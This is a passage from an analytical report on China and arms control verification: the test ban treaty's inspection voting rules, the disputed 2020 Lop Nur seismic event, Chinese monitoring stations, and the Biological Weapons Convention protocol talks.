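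Under a green light rule, abstentions count against a request, so changing the required number of votes by even a few changes how many members can block an inspection by withholding support. With 51 members, a simple majority requires 26 votes, and 26 members can block an inspection. A two-thirds majority requires 34 votes, so 18 members can block one. Under the agreed requirement of 30 votes, 22 members can.

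Sha came down from 34 to 30 after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept the lower number. The United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) records that he formally proposed it on 1 August. At the same meeting, John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, urged everyone to accept the text without changes and said the United States would have preferred stronger inspection rules.

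The United States gave way because it did not want China to follow India in rejecting the treaty. On 9 August, Ramaker proposed replacing the words "a majority of all" with "at least 30 affirmative votes of", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996). The new threshold was halfway between 26 and 34. UNIDIR calls this the only substantive change to the June text.

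China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council. The treaty divides the seats among six regions. Africa has 10 seats, as does the region that combines North America with Western Europe. Latin America has 9, and China's own region, which covers East Asia, South-East Asia and the Pacific, has 8. Eastern Europe has 7, and so does the region made up of the Middle East and South Asia. If every member from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia voted with China, they would have 18 votes, exactly enough to block an inspection under a two-thirds rule. Under the agreed rule, China would need four more votes.

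States in the same region do not vote as a bloc. Egypt, whose support China might have hoped for, complained that the green light rule made inspections too hard to start. China can at least expect a seat, since the allocation rules favor states with nuclear capabilities and monitoring stations.

### What China gained and conceded

The table compares China's main positions during the talks with the treaty that it signed.

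| Issue | What China had asked for | Final treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for a request | The treaty's own monitoring network only | Also national technical means, if lawfully used |
| Votes needed to start | 34 of 51 | 30 of 51 |
| Time before inspectors arrive | Up to about 24 days | No more than about a week |
| Second phase | A new two-thirds vote | Continues unless a majority stops it; drilling needs a separate vote |
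| Length of inspection | Up to 15 days, then up to 30 | 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 |

China did best on the vote to start an inspection. For China, the green light rule was a big improvement on the chemical convention's red light rule. Once an inspection is under way, however, the rules favor those who want it. Stopping it requires a majority of the council, so 26 members would have to vote to end an inspection that 22 could have prevented by abstaining.

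The treaty also gives China and other cautious states some protections. Inspectors may investigate only whether a nuclear explosion took place. The host can use managed access, and the council can make the requesting state pay for the inspection if its request was frivolous or abusive. This last rule would have given China some reassurance after the *Yinhe*, though the same council would have to decide that the request was abusive.

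China made another concession that had little to do with inspectors. It had wanted to keep the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example to exploit natural resources, though it had never conducted any. Almost every other country objected because such explosions could be used to learn about weapons. In June 1996, China accepted a temporary ban on condition that a later review conference could reconsider it.

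China seems to have given up more of its opening positions on inspection than the United States did. But countries can exaggerate their opening positions to gain bargaining room, so the number of concessions is a poor measure of how much a country really gave up. The clearest evidence of China's priorities is that it threatened to walk away over the number of votes needed to let inspectors in, but not over how long they could stay.

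### Signed but not in force

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it could. President Clinton signed for the United States the same day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have all ratified it. The list includes the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and other states with nuclear capabilities. Sha later said that negotiators drew it up from IAEA information. China had insisted that all states capable of testing must join, and had opposed any "waiver clause" that would let the treaty take effect without some of them. Mexico called the article on entry into force the treaty's most serious shortcoming because it made the treaty depend on the will of each of the 44.

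Mexico's worry proved justified. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures but still lacked ratification by nine of the 44, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The nine are China, the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) by the CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty to take effect. Tonga is not one of the 44.

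Until the treaty enters into force, no state can request an inspection. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that this was the case when the United States accused China in 2026 of conducting a small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. China denies the accusation.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Sha responded that China would neither test nor otherwise violate the treaty before its own legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified it, according to The Independent. By then, 26 of the 44 had ratified. The Chinese government has submitted the treaty to the congress, but the CTBTO's *Country Profiles* still list no ratification date for China. The congress does not defy the Communist Party's leaders on national security, so the leaders have almost certainly chosen the delay.

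### Why China has not ratified

Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, wrote that China's congress hesitated because of American behavior. He noted that the United States had pressed others to stop testing and then failed to ratify the treaty itself, after conducting 1,032 tests to China's 45. He was convinced that "were the US to ratify the treaty, China would definitely follow".

This explanation fits the timing and makes sense as bargaining. If China ratified first, it would give up a little leverage over Washington and get little in return. But American inaction does not prevent China from ratifying. Britain and France ratified in 1998, and Russia ratified even after the US Senate had rejected the treaty. Sha was also giving his personal opinion long after he left the negotiations, not making a promise for the Chinese government.

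China may also want to keep the option of testing. The treaty tends to freeze existing differences in weapons knowledge, and UNIDIR points out that this favors the United States, which has the most test data. China has far less data and might want more if it needed new warhead designs.

Still, not ratifying gives China less freedom than it seems to. As a signatory, China accepts that it should not undermine the treaty's purpose, and it has publicly promised not to test. Any state that ratifies can also withdraw later if it decides its supreme interests require it. Refusing to ratify therefore only somewhat reduces the diplomatic damage China would suffer from a future test.

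Fear of inspectors is a weaker explanation for the delay than the negotiations suggest. If China ratified, eight other countries would still have to do so before anyone could request an inspection at Lop Nur. The fear would matter more if Chinese leaders thought their ratification would lead the others to ratify, particularly the United States and India. Given current relations, they have little reason to think so.

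Disagreement inside the government is harder to rule out. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Sha described a case from 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long to extend it. He had worked for years for an indefinite extension and assumed that Beijing agreed. When he arrived in New York for the conference, he found that his government had decided to support only 25 years. By his account, which casts him in a favorable light, he persuaded it to change its position at the last minute, partly by arguing that China should not oppose the many developing countries that wanted an indefinite extension.

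If the story is even roughly accurate, China's chief negotiator did not always know what his own government would decide, which is a reason to be cautious about his confidence that China would follow the United States. The story does not show that anyone in Beijing is blocking the test ban treaty now.

China's wait for the United States to ratify is probably the best single explanation for why it has not ratified, mainly because it has lost so little by waiting. The other nuclear powers have kept their testing moratoriums, so China gets much of the treaty's benefit without admitting inspectors. Sha said in 2016 that the treaty was already "in reality enforced" for the five powers. An American ratification would test his prediction, but the United States is moving away from ratifying. President Trump has threatened to resume testing, and the Arms Control Association reported in September 2026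 that efforts to win the missing ratifications had stopped.

China's official position has barely changed in the meantime. For the 30th anniversary of the moratorium, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) praised China's restraint and said the country supported the treaty's entry into force.

### Monitoring stations in China

Unlike inspections, the monitoring network could start operating before the treaty took effect. China agreed to host eleven stations and a laboratory but was slow to connect them. In August 2013, almost 17 years after China signed the treaty, China and the CTBTO agreed to begin sending data from the Chinese stations to Vienna for testing and evaluation. This is the first formal step toward certification, which confirms that a station meets the technical requirements and delivers reliable data.

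The CTBTO certified its first station in China, the radionuclide station at Lanzhou, in December 2016. Five other stations were regularly sending data by then, according to CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016). The CTBTO certified four more between September and December 2017, and the next, at Kunming, nearly eight years later.

| Type of facility | Certified | Not yet certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
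| Primary seismic | Hailar, Lanzhou (both 2017) | None |
| Auxiliary seismic | None | Baijiatuan, Kunming, Sheshan, Xi'an (all installed) |
| Radionuclide | Lanzhou (2016), Beijing, Guangzhou (both 2017) | None |
| Infrasound | Kunming (2025) | Beijing (under construction) |
| Radionuclide laboratory | None | Beijing (planned) |

Half of China's twelve facilities are therefore certified. Worldwide, the CTBTO (2026) counts more than 300 certified facilities out of a planned 337, or about nine in ten. China is well behind, but most of its uncertified facilities are auxiliary seismic stations, which are less important because they supply data on request to help locate events the primary stations have already detected. Both of China's primary seismic stations are certified.

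Technical difficulty probably does not explain the whole delay. China got five stations certified in about a year once it started, and it had the expertise to build its own detection equipment. Political caution about sending data abroad before the treaty took effect seems a plausible reason for the delay in the earlier years. It explains the gap after 2017 less well, because China was already sending data by then. The pandemic may have contributed, but it started more than two years into that gap.

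Chinese institutions run the stations, so hosting them is much less intrusive than admitting a foreign inspection team. The China Earthquake Administration manages the seismic stations, and a provincial environmental center runs the one at Guangzhou. The armed forces also take an interest. When Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, visited in January 2018, he met the foreign minister and a general from the Central Military Commission's equipment department, according to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*.

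Work has picked up again recently. In October 2025, Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, met the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. They marked the certification at Kunming and started the process for the seismic stations at Sheshan and Xi'an, according to the ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry Sun* (2025). Floyd praised China's progress a few days later, and the ministry welcomed his remarks, according to the Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). China has still not concluded a facility agreement, the legal arrangement that governs the organization's work at stations in a host country.

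### Help with practice inspections

China has done more to help prepare inspectors than its position in the talks might suggest. The CTBTO held a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014. China donated two sets of equipment that it had developed for detecting radioactive noble gases, such as xenon and argon. It also helped run a training course on such equipment and co-hosted a workshop in Yangzhou on inspections, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

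This help was useful, because gas detection is one of the best ways to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. It also carried little risk for China, because the exercise took place in another country. Taking part gave Chinese specialists a close look at how an inspection team works and what its instruments can detect. A practice inspection on Chinese territory, particularly one near Lop Nur, would be better evidence of China's willingness to be inspected.

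## The alleged low-yield test at Lop Nur in June 2020

The United States says China set off a small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, and China denies it. The public evidence is mainly a faint seismic signal.

### How the accusation developed

The State Department reports every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In August 2019, it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had broken the test ban (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). In its April 2020 report, the department said it was concerned because China was digging extensively at Lop Nur, seemed to be preparing to use the site all year round, and had often blocked data from its monitoring stations. The CTBTO responded that the data had flowed without interruption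 since August 2019.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, went much further on 6 February 2026. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including the one in June 2020, and had muffled the explosions to hide them. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. (Yield is the energy of an explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15,000 tons.)

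On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its seismic magnitude as 2.75. He would not say how big the explosion was or whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The State Department has since estimated the yield at 10 tons, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by the German research institute SWP.

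Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing makes the claim about a pretext somewhat plausible. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. But American officials had by then voiced suspicions for more than six years, and a political motive for publicizing the accusation would not make it false.

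SWP faults Beijing for denying the charge without offering a convincing alternative explanation. This seems a little unfair, since a government that had done nothing might have no explanation for such a small tremor. China could still have released recordings from its own seismic stations in Xinjiang, which would have taken little effort and not required letting anyone in.

### What zero yield prohibits

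The treaty bans nuclear explosions without naming a minimum size. Under the zero-yield standard, an experiment is illegal if it produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split, on average, at least one more. Weapons laboratories may still conduct subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress a little plutonium but the reaction dies out.

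The United States has conducted 34 subcritical experiments since 1992. SWP estimates that the nuclear energy released in one is equivalent to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT. A 10-ton nuclear explosion would release about a hundred billion times as much, so it would clearly violate the standard.

The treaty's text does not settle whether China accepts the zero-yield standard. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear test and recommend that the five recognized nuclear powers agree on a definition. But a group of senior advisers to the treaty organization maintained in CTBTO (2019) that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding. Even Yeaw, a harsh critic of the treaty, acknowledged in October 2026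 that the five nuclear powers had agreed on it during the negotiations. A clearer definition would help with experiments near the zero-yield limit, but would make little difference to an explosion of 10 tons.

### One station and two small tremors

The treaty's monitoring network recorded the signal at PS23, its seismic station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan. Yeaw placed the source at Lop Nur, 720 km from the station. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, he said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", and that the data fit neither an earthquake nor a mining blast.

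Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing compressional waves with shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, examined the June 2020 signal and found that its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion.

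But NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one station has a good recording. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" and that a natural event was still possible.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said on 6 February that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the day in June 2020 when the test allegedly took place (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On 17 February, he said it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" that day (Floyd, 2026). The statements are compatible, because the network can record a tremor without being able to identify its cause. Floyd put the network's threshold for identifying a nuclear explosion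 at about 500 tons, and said both events were far too small to assess with confidence from its data alone.

The second tremor complicates the American account, since Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. SWP suggests that an explosion in an underground cavity caused the first signal and the cavity's collapse caused the second. If so, both signals should have come from the same place, but the coordinates Floyd gave are about 60 km apart. Both locations are roughly 100 km southeast of the area where China carried out its earlier underground tests. Location errors can be large for signals this weak, so the coordinates do not rule out a test or a collapse, but they make the collapse theory look more speculative than SWP presents it.

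Small tremors are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. This technique can reveal tremors too weak for the usual methods. He found 30 likely events across a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich Mean Time, which suggests that many came from mining and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours. An analyst would still need to check Kitov's automatic detections, and he did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

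Natural earthquakes also happen near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of Chinese nuclear tests. With good recordings, seismologists can therefore tell earthquakes from nuclear tests at Lop Nur. But that earthquake shook the ground roughly a hundred times as strongly as the 2020 event.

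### How large an explosion the signal implies

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with formulas that they fit to past tests. A widely used one for Soviet tests in hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tons).

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm must equal (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is then about 0.0054 thousand tons, or 5 tons. For such a crude method, this is close to the State Department's 10 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude alone would change the yield by a factor of 2.5.

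The calculation assumes that the explosive was packed tightly into the rock. A state can weaken the signal by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in the middle of a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands into the empty space and loses pressure before it reaches the walls, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s. According to Kitov, seismic stations outside the Soviet Union did not detect a Soviet test in a cavity at Azgir.

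The amount of muffling depends on the rock and the shape of the cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which gave a maximum reduction factor of 70 in salt and an expected factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov puts the factor for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities at about 5 to 10. The table shows both estimates of the unmuffled yield multiplied by these factors.

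| Where the explosion took place | Yield from the formula | Yield from the State Department's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packed in rock, no muffling | 5 tons | 10 tons |
| Long tunnel (factor of 5 to 10) | 27 to 54 tons | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock (20 to 40) | 110 to 220 tons | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt (70) | 380 tons | 700 tons |

If China used a cavity, the figures for hard rock are probably the most relevant, because Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, describe the site as suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

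Other calibrations give larger yields. At North Korea's test site, a magnitude of 2.1 corresponds to at most 10 to 20 tons, according to *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016). The formula above would give less than one ton for the same magnitude. Dando thought the 2020 signal could have come from an explosion of tens of tons without a cavity, or of hundreds of tons or even a thousand inside one.

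By the same formula, the network's 500-ton threshold corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2, or ground motion about 30 times stronger than the 2020 signal. That threshold applies to unmuffled explosions. In a cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, an explosion would have to reach 10,000 to 20,000 tons to produce a signal that large. Few specialists would expect anyone to hide an explosion that big, because the cavity would have to be enormous.

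Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1,000 tons requires a cavity with a radius of around 20 meters. The volume needed grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so 200 to 400 tons would require a radius of about 12 to 15 meters. China could certainly dig a chamber of that size. Keeping the radioactive gas inside would be harder, because it can seep out through cracks in hard rock, and Kitov thinks only thick layers of salt would contain it fully. American officials have not publicly reported detecting any such gas from the alleged test.

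SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points strongly to a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments use much smaller chemical charges. This reasoning is partly circular, because the yield is that large only if China used a cavity to hide the explosion, and it would have had reason to do that mainly if the explosion was nuclear. Without a cavity, the signal fits about 10 tons of explosive, which could easily be chemical.

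### Satellite images and possible motives

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes, but consider this inconclusive because the site is large and a deep explosion might leave nothing visible on the surface. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, more than an hour after the alleged test. They thought this event was unlikely to be related.

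Later images show that China expanded roads, power lines, explosives storage and tunnels at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024, according to SWP. But similar work has gone on at the American and Russian test sites, and a country needs tunnels for permitted experiments as well as banned ones.

China would have reasons to test, since it has little data from past tests and is building many new warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have wanted to make warheads safer against accidents, to design smaller or less powerful ones, or to learn how to detect other countries' hidden tests. They also suggest that a permitted safety experiment may have accidentally produced a yield, as some American safety tests did in the 1950s.

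The military value of a test depends heavily on its size. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material. The smallest and largest yields in the table above would therefore have quite different implications for China's weapons program. The public evidence seems sufficient to justify an inspection but not to establish that China tested.

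### What could settle the question

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020 and 30 council members had agreed, inspectors could have reached Lop Nur before the short-lived evidence faded. Because the treaty is not in force, inspections, formal requests for clarification, and confidence-building measures are unavailable. Only the treaty's fourth means of verification, the monitoring network, is operating, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported from an April 2026 press conference. At that press conference, Floyd said his organization was "way less confident" about detecting explosions below 500 tons.

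An inspection now would be much harder because the xenon and argon that inspectors look for have decayed. Inspectors would probably have to find the cavity and drill for longer-lived traces such as cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 km in any direction, so a single inspection could not cover both of Floyd's locations. The United States would need a more precise location, which it may have from its own intelligence.

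A voluntary visit would be easier to arrange but less convincing, because the hosts could show one clean tunnel and leave out another. To settle the 2020 case, China would have to let experts choose where to go, take samples and perhaps drill. Sharing seismic data would be a less intrusive first step. Recordings from Chinese stations closer to Lop Nur could show where the tremors began and whether they looked like explosions. China could also set off a chemical explosion of known size at the site to show how signals travel from there to PS23.

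Seismometers near the tunnels could detect much smaller explosions in future tests than the global network can. Distant stations can also detect smaller explosions when they have recordings of earlier tests for comparison. Liang cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who think such comparisons could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. But an experiment barely over the zero-yield limit might release too little energy for any seismometer to distinguish it from a permitted one. Radiation detectors beside the experiment could show whether a chain reaction had taken place, but they might also reveal something about the device, so China and the United States would both want to limit what the detectors recorded.

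China has let American weapons experts into Lop Nur before. The Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the late 1970s and then arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, describes how the visitors gathered information about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which helps analysts estimate a test's yield from its seismic magnitude. The visits therefore also give Chinese officials good reason to see visitors as intelligence collectors.

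More recently, according to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined. Accepting might have put pressure on China to open Lop Nur in return.

### Proposals for monitoring and visits in 2026

Yeaw said in April 2026 that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps, including on nuclear testing. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reported that diplomats could not confirm that Washington had put anything in writing.

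On 1 May, France, Britain and the United States publicly proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers discuss ways to build confidence about test monitoring. One aim was to improve detection of "tests of any yield", so that countries could check each other's compliance with the zero-yield standard. The plan might or might not involve site visits, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). It would apply to American sites as well as Chinese ones, which fits China's usual demand for equal treatment.

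The United States also worked on detection by itself, setting off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada site on 30 September to study what a decoupled explosion looks like. The experiment included radioactive tracers, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026), and the Energy Department plans to use the data to improve its detection models. The results could help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, but the rock in Nevada differs from that at Lop Nur, and China has little reason to trust an analysis that only Americans can check.

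On 6 October, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, wrote that the Trump administration was pushing for such visits. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that, according to one of CNN's sources, China had raised the idea first, in meetings earlier in the year, and the two sides had discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Both accounts could be true if China suggested laboratory visits and the Americans wanted to add test sites. American officials would learn almost nothing about what happened at Lop Nur from visiting a laboratory.

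The contacts were informal and mostly took place around meetings of the five nuclear powers. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, covered CNN's report fairly favorably on 7 October. It presented the visits as a way to build trust, separate from the three-way arms control talks that Trump wanted and Beijing rejected. It also noted that in March China had shown diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing, though a retired facility holds few current secrets.

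On 8 October, Yeaw repeated the accusation against China at a public event at the United Nations and argued that the treaty's monitoring could not verify zero yield. Several diplomats told Arms Control Today that his presentation was "confrontational".

The next day, senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that China had not proposed reciprocal visits. At the foreign ministry's press conference, a reporter asked spokeswoman Mao Ning whether she could confirm the talks and whether China was willing to exchange visits. She replied only that the reports did not match the facts, according to Phoenix Television. She did not say which part was wrong or whether China would accept visits if someone else proposed them.

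## A verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention

China calls for a binding agreement on biological weapons with international verification, and the United States has opposed one for most of the time since 2001. These positions are roughly the reverse of those the two countries hold on Lop Nur.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. According to an official paper from the convention's first review, quoted in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023), members understood "from the very beginning" that verification would be national rather than international. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections, and Western governments did not insist on them, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another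 can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China or any other permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes legally binding, politically binding and voluntary layers of compliance tools, and calls verification an "elusive" fourth. The politically binding layer consists mainly of yearly declarations, which nobody checks on site, about such things as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defensive research. China says it has submitted one every year since the late 1980s. By early December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 members had submitted one for that year.

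### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it. Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) points out that this works badly in biology because organisms reproduce and die. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if nothing limited its growth. A government could therefore destroy all but one frozen vial of its stock before inspectors arrived and grow the rest back later.

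Equipment is also weak evidence, because the steel tanks in which companies grow microbes for vaccines can be used to grow anthrax. Early research on a dangerous virus can look the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. The convention bans agents based on their purpose and quantity rather than from a list. This keeps it up to date as science changes, but it means an inspector has to judge what a laboratory is for.

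Inspectors can still find inconsistencies, such as a vaccine plant that buys far more growth medium than its output requires. UN inspectors in Iraq had suspicions of this kind about a plant that supposedly made animal feed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. But even with exceptional powers after a war, those inspectors needed about four years.

In 1993, a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, governments have not thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since then, although biology has changed greatly.

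### The protocol talks of 1995 to 2001

The experts' report led to negotiations in Geneva on a protocol, which would be an additional treaty with its own organization and inspectors. The draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations.

Governments agreed fairly easily that there should be declarations, but not on what they should cover. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for Further Consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* (1999) devoted about 45 pages to declarations. The headings for lists of agents, equipment and quantity thresholds were still in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed to include. China accepted declarations, as it had for its chemical industry.

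Visits were more divisive. Random visits would encourage honest declarations, because any declared site might receive inspectors. Clarification visits would address a declaration that looked wrong or incomplete. The European Union wanted both. The United States, under pressure from its drug industry, resisted random visits but was more open to clarification visits. China generally wanted visits to depend on the host's consent.

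An investigation would be closer to a challenge inspection, with a council of member states voting on whether it went ahead. China favored a green light rule, under which an investigation would need the council's approval, as it had for the test ban. The United States also leaned toward a green light for investigations of facilities, while several European governments preferred a red light, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. On intrusiveness, China and the United States were probably closer to each other than either was to those European governments.

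They were much further apart on trade. Article X of the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western exporters, coordinates restrictions on the same goods to keep them out of weapons programs. Iran's main demand was to remove these restrictions, and it argued that countries that accepted a protocol should not face extra controls. China took a similar position and submitted a short working paper, *Specific measures to strengthen implementation of article 10 of the BTWC* (1997), on how to put Article X into practice. The United States and the Europeans refused to give up their right to deny exports because they did not think visits could provide enough assurance to replace those controls.

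This demand was partly self-interested, since China bought Western biotechnology. But a country that opens its laboratories to inspectors who find nothing wrong can also fairly ask what it gets in return.

### The American rejection

In March 2001, the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. On 25 July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

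The first objection, that the visits were too weak, was partly of Washington's own making, because American negotiators had helped weaken them. It still had some merit, since inspectors would have gone mostly to declared sites, and a government with a secret program would be unlikely to declare it. The other two objections resemble China's complaints in the test ban talks about inspectors acting as spies. The United States had a lot to protect, including the largest biodefense program and a leading drug industry.

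The group worked by consensus, so the American decision halted its work. CBW Events reports that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States. In December 2001, the United States tried to end the group's mandate. China therefore never had to decide whether to sign the protocol or admit inspectors under it.

### Is China's support cheap?

China has backed a protocol ever since. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs regrets that the negotiations failed and lists many later initiatives, including a joint statement with Russia in October 2021 on strengthening the convention. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told the UN that verification was "the most effective means to address compliance concerns" and urged "some countries" to stop obstructing it (Shen 2024, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*).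 A year later, he asked members to lay the groundwork for resuming negotiations (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). China also supports creating a dedicated international agency for biological arms control.

A skeptic would say that China risks nothing by supporting verification, because the United States will reliably reject a protocol. The timing is consistent with that view. When a protocol was within reach, China argued that visits should require consent and investigations should require a vote. After the talks collapsed, it praised verification with far fewer reservations. The Obama administration confirmed in 2009 that it would not return to the protocol, and in 2021 the United States said it would oppose new calls that ignored the problems of 2001, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

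China's public statements also leave out the difficult parts. The 2025 white paper calls for a protocol but does not specify whether inspectors could make random visits, whether a host country could refuse them, or how many votes it would take to start an investigation. According to the foreign ministry's summary, China's 2023 working paper on verification mainly argues that a mechanism is desirable and that members should discuss it in depth.

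But the skeptic's account is incomplete. China took part in six years of negotiations while the United States was still participating, with no guarantee that they would fail. It already receives more chemical inspections than any other country, in an industry with plenty of trade secrets. And after two decades of publicly supporting a protocol, China would find it embarrassing to refuse one if the United States changed its mind. China would probably accept a protocol, but one with weaker visits and investigations than the Europeans wanted in 2001.

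China's position on export controls has changed more than its position on verification. It adopted controls on biological exports in 2002, and an older page from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions contacts with the Australia Group. In a 2011 working paper, China still called for "doing away with unreasonable limitations" on cooperation. In 2016, China and Pakistan proposed a new arrangement that would cover both export controls and cooperation under the convention. China had moved from mostly criticizing the Australia Group to offering an alternative in which it would have a say. The ministry now describes effective export controls as important for preventing proliferation, while insisting on developing countries' right to peaceful technology.

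### The working group since 2022

In December 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with a mandate that included verification and "possible legally-binding measures". UNIDIR (2024) notes that this put verification explicitly on the agenda for the first time in 20 years. The first debate on verification, in December 2023, showed that many countries were still in the "early stages of conceptual thinking".

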